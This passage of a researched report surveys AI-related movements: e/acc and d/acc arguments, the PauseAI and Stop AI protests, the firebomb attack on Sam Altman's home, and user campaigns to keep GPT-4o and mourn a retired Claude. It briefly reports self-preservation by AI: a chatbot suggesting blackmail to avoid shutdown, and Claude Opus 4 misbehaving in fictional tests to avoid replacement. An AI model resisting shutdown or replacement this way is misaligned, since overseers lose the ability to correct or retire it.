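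In this version, thermodynamics no longer supplies the goal. A wildfire turns a forest's stored energy into entropy much faster than the living forest would, but accelerationists do not advocate burning forests. The founders begin their argument with "entropy" and end it with "utility", a switch that excludes the wildfire but needs a separate defence. The argument also now depends on whether the machines that win a competition for resources would be conscious. The founders write that unconscious "zombie" minds would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but they offer no evidence for this.

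They also call the simple wish for humans to survive anthropocentric, and expect later generations to regard it as we now regard the belief that the sun orbits the earth. But that belief was a factual mistake that astronomers could correct, and wanting one's grandchildren to be alive in a hundred years is not a mistake of that kind.

### The case that does not need physics

Many supporters ignore the thermodynamics, and e/acc has other arguments that don't depend on it.

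One argument against delay is that if AI will cure diseases, slowing it down means some people die who would have lived. In *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant says that most supporters are apolitical people who like new technology and see a ban on AI as they would see a ban on penicillin. They also think a rogue AI is so unlikely that the expected deaths from one are far fewer than the lives AI would save.

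The second belief is essential. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths and that a pause would postpone this by one year, so that 30 million more people would die. If the pause also reduced the chance of an AI killing all 8 billion people alive by more than 0.375 percentage points, it would save more lives on average than it lost, even without counting future generations. An accelerationist can reasonably reply that a pause would not reduce the risk at all, or would add to it by giving one government control over AI. But the deaths caused by delay are not evidence for either claim.

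The market argument is that competition will make AI serve people better than any central plan could. Beff Jezos compared this to the pandemic, when, he said, China chose one policy for the whole country while American states tried different ones and learned from the results. The comparison assumes that people survive their mistakes and can correct them, as a state can by copying its neighbour's policy, but nobody could do that if an AI killed everyone. Competition also does more to deter companies from harming their customers than from harming other people. The commenter who defended Verdon thinks the real disagreement between the two camps is whether markets can keep AI under control, and that anyone who trusts markets to do so will find most fear of AI misplaced.

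The third argument is for open access. When they spoke in March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, Meta's language model, had just leaked, so people could download and run it themselves. Bayeslord welcomed the leak. He argued that if a few companies keep powerful models to themselves while everyone else's tools and defences stay weak, a criminal who obtains such a model will have an enormous advantage, whereas if capable models spread gradually, everyone's defences will improve along with them. He also worried that regulators could easily control the supply of AI chips because so few companies make them.

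This is a serious argument, but it assumes that defenders can adapt about as fast as attackers. A hospital may need months to replace its software, while an attacker may be able to download a model in an afternoon. Verdon has continued to argue for decentralised AI. Reason's interview with him, *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), has a headline question about whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", a reference to the American right to bear arms.

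In person, Verdon can sound more moderate than his slogans. He later debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy said that disaster would follow if nobody improved policy and institutions. Verdon replied that "we should do all that" but that it was "far too early", as quoted in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* calls this more moderate Verdon "Actually Based Beff Jezos". Someone who thinks regulation is premature has more room to change his mind when the evidence changes than someone who thinks it defies the will of the universe.

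Critics suspect that the philosophy is superficial. *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), from the accelerationist blog Xenogothic, calls it a rebranding of "neoliberalist market optimism". Verdon sells AI hardware and Andreessen invests in AI companies, so both would profit if people followed their advice. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, though open access would also hurt some companies that investors own.

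### Why it spread

The founders chose the name partly to annoy supporters of effective altruism (EA). "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," Beff Jezos said on the March call. The parody drew some of its audience from EA, because effective altruists had to explain e/acc in order to object to it.

They also avoided explaining themselves fully. Bayeslord said they were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, so they posted short principles and let readers recognise their own beliefs in them. He thought this vagueness had protected them by giving critics less to attack. Nobody could be sure how serious they were, and Verdon admits his first announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately silly or provocative post. This ambiguity also helped, because new supporters could enjoy the joke in public and decide later whether they believed it.

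Joining e/acc was free, took a few seconds and did not require friends in the movement. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a veteran of the Extropians' mailing lists writes that he looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and had found none so far. Because joining was so easy, the label is a poor guide to a person's beliefs. In October 2022 a Twitter user reported meeting an e/acc supporter who said the point was to let robots kill us and explore the galaxy. Bayeslord, in contrast, said he never wanted to see another tweet claiming that e/acc opposed work on alignment.

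Supporters did share opponents, whom they called "decels", "doomers" and "hall monitors", terms that could apply to a safety researcher, a European regulator or a cautious manager at Google. The New Atlantis concluded that e/acc supporters were clearer about what they opposed than what they wanted. It also cites an informal Twitter poll in which supporters split about evenly between left and right, so in 2023 shared opponents mattered more than party.

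The movement also made some people feel better about their work. Verdon said that friends who built powerful technologies were depressed because everyone told them they were bad, and that he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". In the terms Robert Benford used to describe the campaign against nuclear weapons, this gave supporters a reason to act that did not depend on fear, and engineers could take part simply by doing their jobs.

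These explanations all come from people accounting for e/acc's success after it happened. Twitter users constantly invent mock philosophies, and most disappear even when they have a funny name and an enemy. E/acc also benefited from ChatGPT, which made AI famous six months after the movement began, and from a billionaire who liked joining its calls. Comparing e/acc with similar labels that failed would help show how much the founders' methods contributed.

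### What it took from Nick Land

According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Accelerationism and the 'Post-Labor' Dystopia*, the critical theorist Benjamin Noys took the word "accelerationism" from a 1967 science fiction novel and applied it in 2010 to French philosophers of the 1970s who wanted to push capitalism to its extreme. Karl Marx made a related argument in 1848, when he supported free trade because he thought it would hasten revolution. White supremacists who hope to bring about social collapse through violence also use the word, but e/acc has a different origin, and bayeslord has disavowed violence in its name.

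E/acc draws mainly on the British philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s described capitalism as an intelligence that develops by itself and uses human beings to do it. The first newsletter includes Land's line that accelerationism is "the self-awareness of capitalism". The founders also took the concept of the technocapital singularity from him, and in a footnote to their July text they credit him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

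E/acc mostly dropped Land's bleakness and promises people cures, jobs and spaceships from a process that he never expected to benefit them. *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (Science and Culture Today, 2026) discusses an essay in which the philosopher Vincent Lê presents Land's work as an attack on human narcissism. Land wanted readers to face the fact that neither they nor their values will survive, and he thought capitalism was leading to humanity's extinction and replacement by a superintelligence. Lê argues that this differs radically from what people now call accelerationism. On the March call, Andreessen summarised Land as saying that the machine has its own goals and has enslaved mankind, and he and Masad then agreed that it was "actually good".

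Verdon's break is less complete. He and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that some supporters, including Verdon, consider themselves post-humanists. Roose quotes the AI researcher Peter Park, who called e/acc a dangerous ideology "inspired by replacing humanity with AI". That is unfair to someone who joined because of technology's benefits, such as penicillin, but it is a reasonable worry about the founding texts. Land was also an awkward predecessor for an optimistic movement, because he had by then endorsed far-right ideas about race and authoritarian rule.

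### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a rival to e/acc in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He called it d/acc, with the "d" standing for "defensive", and also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". Buterin agrees that technology has made life much better and shares e/acc's fear of concentrated power. But he thinks people should choose which technologies to accelerate and favour those that make it easier to defend than to attack.

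In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained why he does not expect competition alone to prevent a monopoly. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the leader's percentage lead stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the lead widens. For example, if one company starts with 1.1 units of capability and another with 1.0, and both double every year, the leader is still 10% ahead after ten years. But if each company's growth rate rises in proportion to its capability, because better AI builds better AI, the leader has 110 units by the time the follower reaches 10. Buterin's worst case is a sudden breakthrough that lets one developer find all the other improvements before anyone else.

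This is a strong objection to e/acc because it starts from e/acc's own goal of keeping power dispersed. The objection depends on growth being faster than exponential and on rivals being unable to copy the leader's discoveries. Leaks and open models make copying easier, which is one reason both camps like them.

D/acc also gave people something to build. The programme for *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) describes a one-day summit at an Ethereum conference that covered pandemic defence, computer security and decentralised AI, among other subjects. It is unclear whether these technologies can keep up with AI, since some defences, such as vaccine factories, take years to build even if everyone supports them.

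Buterin and Verdon debated each other in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast that Andreessen's investment firm released through a16z crypto on 25 March 2026. Buterin argued for decentralised defences against any one group gaining control of AI. Verdon answered that accelerating technology broadly is the best protection against monopoly, according to a short account on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's news page. If that summary is accurate, the two men agree that concentrated control is a danger, and Verdon most needs to answer Buterin's point about unequal growth.

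### Did the movement die or join the government?

People disagree about what has happened to e/acc since then, and some in 2026 consider it mostly dead. The best evidence for a decline is still Justen's impression that fewer people use the label than in 2024. One explanation is that enthusiasm for AI stopped setting anyone apart once so many companies were selling AI. Another is that e/acc lost its purpose when the American government began to oppose regulation. These explanations imply different dates for the decline. If politics was the cause, people should have started removing the tag after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

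Verdon himself is still active. According to its chapter list, the podcast spends more than twenty of its 98 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation, so he had not abandoned the physics. An undated interview, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, also has a long chapter on it. On 9 April Andreessen Horowitz reposted the debate as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), on a page that also advertised an episode against pausing AI. One founder therefore still has a platform, but it belongs to the firm of his most famous supporter, so it is weak evidence that he still has a movement.

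The other view is that e/acc succeeded and its ideas passed into the tech right. Some people associated with e/acc made the same move. Andreessen switched his support to the Republicans, partly because he thought the Biden administration was trying to dictate to the technology industry. O'Neill became deputy secretary of health in 2025. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name when he commented on Trump's 2024 election win.

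The White House also shared e/acc's hostility to effective altruists. Verdon and bayeslord spent 2022 mocking them, and in 2026 a White House memo accused them of preferring "shrimp over families", as Khaleej Times reported. The accusation resembles an e/acc joke, but the administration could have arrived at it without e/acc's help, since effective altruists were by then funding campaigns for regulation that it opposed.

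The evidence that the tech right adopted e/acc's choice of enemy is stronger than the evidence that it adopted e/acc's doctrine. Andreessen already believed that the country needed faster growth when he asked the founders whether his view counted as e/acc. Investors in AI would have had a financial reason to oppose regulation even without e/acc's arguments from thermodynamics. E/acc gave them a name and an audience of engineers. Their case to politicians has been about beating China, which hardly features in e/acc's founding texts.

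E/acc's founders and the tech right's critics describe the movement's stance on state power in almost opposite ways. When bayeslord explained in 2023 why he had helped start e/acc, he said he didn't want to live in a panopticon. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) accuses e/acc of subordinating human dignity to technology, and Homeland Security News Wire reports that people call Silicon Valley's accelerationists "Tech-Fascists" for supporting authoritarian politics and mass surveillance.

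## Case history: the groups that want AI slowed or stopped

For years the AI safety community made its case mostly to researchers, executives and officials rather than the public. Some members feared that wider attention would start a race to build superintelligence, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Street protest began in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. In May, a year after the first e/acc posts, Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. The letter inspired the group's name. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

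PauseAI wants governments to agree to a worldwide pause on building more powerful AI systems, overseen by an international agency that would decide when work could safely resume. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher who directs the British branch, explains the plan in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026). He thinks governments could enforce a pause because the supply of AI chips depends on so few companies, a fact that also worried bayeslord, one of e/acc's founders. Under the plan, any large enough group of countries could also veto the release of a superhuman system. Miller hopes this would let countries without leading AI companies demand a share of the benefits.

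### A split over breaking the law

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, which the group forbids. Holly Elmore, who runs the independent organisation PauseAI US, says she "kicked them out" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. A Stop AI press release (2025) names Derek Allen as a third co-founder and gives the slogan for a July protest at OpenAI's office as "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!"

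Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told The Atlantic that his group's protests involve standing in one place and perhaps giving a speech, "but not preventing people from going to work or blocking the streets". Stop AI's founders studied Gene Sharp's 1973 book on nonviolent action, which covers sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately seeking imprisonment. Both details come from *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. Stop AI was tiny even by the standards of this field, with four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, according to a count quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

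In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The same month a protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called one speaker a murderer; the speaker chairs a trust that helps govern Anthropic. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* also names Émile Torres, co-author of the TESCREAL thesis, as one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters. Stop AI shared Yudkowsky's fear of extinction but attacked both him and the wider community that had spread his arguments.

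Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), although the group later said it had removed him. In September he went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, one of three people to hold hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices that month. A hunger strike suits a movement with few members because one person can attract reporters. But it puts pressure on a company only if its staff or customers care what happens to the striker, and Anthropic kept developing its models.

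Two months later, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to the company's offices and murder people. Stop AI said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons, and that it had warned the authorities and AI companies. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026, when Goldman wrote about the group. Stop AI continued under new leaders who say they are committed to nonviolence. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since the split, but PauseAI had organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024.

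### How many people turn up

Alistair Stewart organised PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. "There were just the two of us," Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. In May 2024 about 20 people protested in London, as part of a day of action that PauseAI advertised as taking place in 14 cities (ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024)). A protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people.

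On 28 February 2026 the groups Pull the Plug and PauseAI led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that about 300 people were marching at the peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including people who came only to the discussion afterwards.

Crowds in San Francisco were similar in size. A protest there in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. For a larger march in July, Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* cites the San Francisco Chronicle's figure of over 200, while RF-News' *San Francisco*, a report in a German party newspaper, gives about 350. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, wanted an international agreement, including China, to stop training more powerful models while leaving existing ones in use.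 RF-News lists both PauseAI and Stop AI among the march's supporters, despite their split.

Miller estimates that attendance at his protests has doubled about every seven months. If 300 people came in February 2026, that rate implies about 700 by late November and a million in nearly seven years. Trazzi questioned the trend in a comment under Miller's post, pointing out that only about half of the February marchers belonged to PauseAI. Miller agreed that nobody should take the seven months literally. He added that a protest in February 2025 was small because he had been too busy to organise it properly, and that attendance always depends heavily on the work that goes into it. This counts against his claim that AI's progress will be the main cause of PauseAI's growth. If attendance depends on how much time organisers have, hiring more staff may matter as much as AI's progress.

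Events in September 2026 gave his claim a better test. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and newspapers reported that AI agents had hacked companies, tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI within days, according to Foot. The group marched to Downing Street on 21 November, and *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026) put the crowd at "hundreds". If 20,000 people had signed up and 500 marched, one in forty would have come. Some of the others may live far from London, but Doug McAdam's work on Freedom Summer would lead us to expect this gap, since filling in a form takes much less effort than giving up a Saturday to march.

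### Volunteers and paid creators

Anyone can join PauseAI through its public server on the chat platform Discord, just as anyone can put "e/acc" in a profile without doing anything more, but PauseAI then tries to give people work. It trained about 60 volunteers at a conference in London in June 2025, and it starts local groups in cities with enough enthusiasts. It also holds conferences just before protests, because people sign up more readily for a talk and organisers can then invite them to march. Early in 2026 Miller counted about 20 British volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who reliably came when asked. The British operation cost about £100,000 a year.

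Meeting other members can also lead people to go further than the group allows. Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI, a cautious organisation, and formed the kind of personal tie that McAdam linked to risky activism.

PauseAI leaves most mass persuasion to other organisations, some of which now pay for it. Nitasha Tiku visited one such effort, the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, for a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The eight-week programme took about a dozen video creators, including one who had previously made videos about books. During the programme, they had to devote at least 60% of their posts to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through a similar scheme and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

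Sponsoring other creators gives the organisations an audience they lack. ControlAI is a British nonprofit that lobbies politicians and doesn't hold demonstrations. The videos on its YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that got 1.8 million, though Green told Tiku he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". Many of those viewers would have watched SciShow whatever the subject, so the view counts don't measure how many people believed the message.

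Audiences also favor the most frightening version of a story. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He said that the video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder", based on a detail from Anthropic's paper, and that it then reached 10 million views.

AI's promoters also pay creators. WIRED reported that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video promoting the message of Build American AI, a pro-industry group. The agency running the campaign wanted creators to talk about why America had to beat China. The campaign has less in common with e/acc's late-night calls than anything PauseAI does, because the creators need not have any interest in the cause.

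### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, briefly setting a security gate on fire but injuring nobody. Less than an hour later, prosecutors say, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old community college student from Texas, who was holding a jug of kerosene (SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026)).

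In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges. An FBI official called the attack planned and targeted, while his public defender called it a property crime "at best" (El Nuevo Día, *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI*, 2026). In June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel and might have been an accomplice (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). On 8 July the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

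No court had ruled on his motive by then. According to court filings, he had written that AI was a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction" (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, WTOP News, 2026). Prosecutors say he also carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis and had previously advocated peaceful measures (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). His parents also say he had recently become mentally ill. Both accounts could be true, since illness might explain why he acted and his beliefs might explain whom he targeted.

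PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its Discord server over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. One from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

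Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. She cited the threats against OpenAI's offices the previous November as a warning. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, said that people too easily confuse violent extremists with groups that want regulation or a pause. He added that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints.

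If frightening videos led one viewer in a million to consider violence, a video with 10 million viewers would produce ten such people. Weiss-Blatt could therefore be right that some violence is foreseeable, and PauseAI could also be right that almost everyone who hears its argument remains peaceful. Transformer points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

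Violence against AI's supporters has other sources. That April, Axios reported, an Indianapolis legislator said someone had fired at his home and left a note reading "no more data centers". After the attack on Altman, people in AI safety condemned the suspect, while ordinary Instagram users joked about paying his bail.

Some activists still speak recklessly. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, dismissed John Sherman as its director of public engagement a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording. A person who thinks everyone will otherwise die might conclude that burning one building is justified. But even if that person is right about the danger, burning OpenAI's offices would leave its rivals free to continue and make a negotiated pause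 harder to win. Protest groups can teach that argument without hiding their fears. Expecting only them to stop talking about extinction would make little sense, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a public statement about the risk in 2023.

### How each side uses the other

Within days of the firebomb attack, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the inflammatory rhetoric of "doomers". Elmore, who had been on her way to lobby Congress, complained that this was a smear. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising now mattered more because it gave people "something other than violence to do".

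A similar exchange followed WIRED's report on influencers. On 4 May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, circulated extracts and called the campaign a sign of "Big Tech's desperation". The two sides also react to each other in fundraising. Transformer argues that safety advocates need a popular movement partly because Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees, says it has raised $140 million. David Sacks, who blames safety advocates for the public's dislike of AI, has launched his own committee.

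Countermovement theory predicts this kind of mutual provocation, but these exchanges don't show that anyone joined because of them. PauseAI's one documented surge came in September 2026, and Miller credited Coxon for it. The White House's attacks on effective altruists in the same weeks may also have helped. Earlier that year, Miller had called AI companies and AI's progress PauseAI's "most effective marketing tool".

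### Ordinary members and the fear of dilution

The protesters in San Francisco in March were mostly men, nearly all white, and carried signs that few passers-by would have understood. Transformer, a newsletter whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that such a movement cannot win alone. Alex McCoy of the political group Humans First told the newsletter that Congress will respond to whichever organised constituencies show up, and that safety advocates' concerns "will be left out" if they avoid politics. Polling by the Seismic Foundation, which works on AI safety communications, found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI. McCoy would therefore recruit people through concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, which he thinks all stem from a few investors and executives having too much power.

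The commentator Anton Leicht thinks such a coalition would drop extinction as soon as it became inconvenient. He also thinks the safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could lose both. His worry is reasonable because a government could satisfy many potential allies without making AI safer. It could move a data centre to another county or make companies pay illustrators for their work, while training of more powerful models continued.

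PauseAI tries to attract people with other fears about AI while keeping its main demand intact. Miller treats fear of losing one's job as a "stepping stone" towards fear of extinction, and says that having the main demand in the group's name makes it harder to water down. The name may keep PauseAI's leaders committed to that demand, but its allies have different names and demands.

February's march in London brought the two kinds of concern together. Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier. They wanted legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. One marcher, a picture-book author or illustrator, had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Others worried about data centres' water use. Fournes told the crowd that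 they disagreed about many things but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down".

By the end of the year the two groups were calling separate marches. PauseAI organised the one on 21 November, and the marchers interviewed in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* talked about superintelligence and extinction. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invites people to another on 5 December, also starting at the BBC. Its form offers a choice of blocs, such as climate, trade union or student, and its list of grievances includes copyright, surveillance and the environment but not extinction. The groups may not have quarrelled, since each might draw a bigger crowd with its own message.

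## Case studies: communities devoted to particular AI models

Some communities form around a single AI model, and in August 2025 two of them attracted wide attention within a week. One held a funeral in San Francisco for a retired version of Claude, and the other campaigned online to get GPT-4o back. A third, older circle posts on X its long, strange conversations with language models.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

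OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Complaints soon filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Some users had built their work around the old model, while others felt they had lost a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression.

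People who felt this way found one another through Reddit, the hashtag #keep4o and a Change.org petition that had been open since April. They could take part without knowing anyone in the movement or moving to San Francisco. In China, where people reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks, users formed their own online groups. Some reportedly wrote to Microsoft and SoftBank, which had invested in OpenAI, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*.

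Members often gave their chatbot a name and spoke of its "soul". One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Members also wrote eulogies, one of which began "Rest in latent space", a pun on the term for a model's internal representation of data.

On 10 August Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back, and paying subscribers soon had it again. He called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on for work, and wrote that people seemed more attached to AI models than to earlier technology. The backlash almost certainly caused this reversal, but #keep4o was only a small part of it. A search for English posts with the hashtag between 6 and 14 August found just 381 accounts.

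The campaign later grew but achieved less. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Posts under the hashtag peaked around that date, and the petition passed 20,000 signatures, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) pointed out that 0.1% of 800 million users is still 800,000 people. Petitioners also objected that free users could not select the model and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5.

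Altman had said in August that usage would decide how long the old models stayed, so OpenAI was at least applying a test it had announced. The company had also disrupted many people that month who had no special attachment to GPT-4o. By February most of them had moved on, and the devoted users no longer had their support.

Users at first wanted the model back, but their demands then became more modest, as the Chinese technology site ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* recounts. After OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that it sometimes moved sensitive conversations to another model, they demanded that it stop. In February 2026 a new petition asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for non-commercial research. The petition had only 472 signatures by October. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February, with several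 hundred paper cranes.

In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights under an open licence, or at least promise not to delete them. The coalition said OpenAI's safety report had rated the model low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy. ITHome reported that OpenAI had not responded as of 11 October. Software developers could still use some versions, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on a marketing and technology site, says OpenAI will shut those down in January 2027.

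### What researchers found in the posts

Two researchers read all 1,482 posts in the August sample for *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Of these posts, 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks; 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the study's ten categories.

Lai then used lists of words and phrases to test whether losing the choice of model had turned private grievances into a campaign about rights. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 28% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", the share was 52%. Talk of grief and friendship showed no such pattern.

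The study concludes that taking away users' choice was a key catalyst. That is plausible, but someone who complains of being forced to use a model is already close to complaining about rights, so the two word lists may partly measure the same grievance. The accounts averaged nearly four posts each, so a few prolific people could have had a large effect on the results. Following the same users over several weeks would show whether their complaints changed.

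A much larger study covers August 2025 to March 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sort them. Many posts gave no reason for keeping GPT-4o or made no specific demand. Among those that did, the most common were:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of 22,879 posts giving a reason | Demand | Share of 27,560 posts making a demand |
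|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% | OpenAI should explain and answer for its decisions | 46% |
| Conversational style and quality of replies | 31% | Keep or restore access | 42% |
| Users' rights | 29% | Stop altering or switching the model | 21% |
| No equal replacement | 28% | Let users choose their model | 20% |

Posts could fall into more than one category. The column on demands is less reliable than the column on reasons. One person independently recoded the reasons in 200 posts and agreed moderately well with a panel of language models, but nobody had yet checked the demands this way.

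Only 2% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about switching to another model or service. Lai suggests this is because protest is the only option left if Rui exists only in GPT-4o and so can't be taken to a competitor. But people who moved happily to Google's Gemini would have stopped posting under #keep4o, so a count of those posts would understate how many switched.

Estimates of how common attachment was also depend on whose posts researchers read. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of 150 posts, found emotional attachment or dependence in 38% of the English ones and 78% of the Japanese ones. Attachment is what brings members to the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where they discuss romantic relationships with chatbots. After OpenAI's January announcement, one member wrote of alternating between panic and tears at the office over the loss of "Nyx". Another grieved for her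 companion, Marko, while understanding that she had helped to create him. She recalled him telling her that he came from her, and she called him her reflection.

### A funeral for Claude

On 2 August 2025, about 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse to mourn Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had scheduled for retirement on 21 July. The event took place five days before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. One speaker said, "Maybe everything I am is downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet." The evening ended with what Platformer calls a "necromantic resurrection ritual". Platformer's columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. People could take part without deciding how serious they were, as with e/acc's early jokes.

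The writer Robin Sloan was invited to a funeral for a retired Claude model but didn't go. The retirement made him wonder what Anthropic could charge for the old weights, and *What's an old AI model worth?* (Sloan, 2025) puts the answer somewhere between $100,000 and $100 million. His question is useful because a retired model, despite the funeral, can survive as a file that somebody could run again. *In remembrance of Sonnet 3.6*, a LessWrong tribute to another retired Claude model, makes this point by comparing a shutdown to "an easily reversed coma".

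The funeral was more a ceremony than a protest, but some admirers approached the company. Shortly before the model's retirement, one emailed Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. *A letter to Kyle Fish on the retirement of Claude 3 Sonnet* complains that Anthropic gave the public no official way to contact him.

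Three months later, on 4 November, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed, but did not promise to act on them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives the loss to users who value a particular model as one reason for the policy. The others are research, the possibility that models have morally relevant experiences, and safety, since in tests using fictional scenarios Claude Opus 4 had sometimes misbehaved to avoid being replaced when it had no other option.

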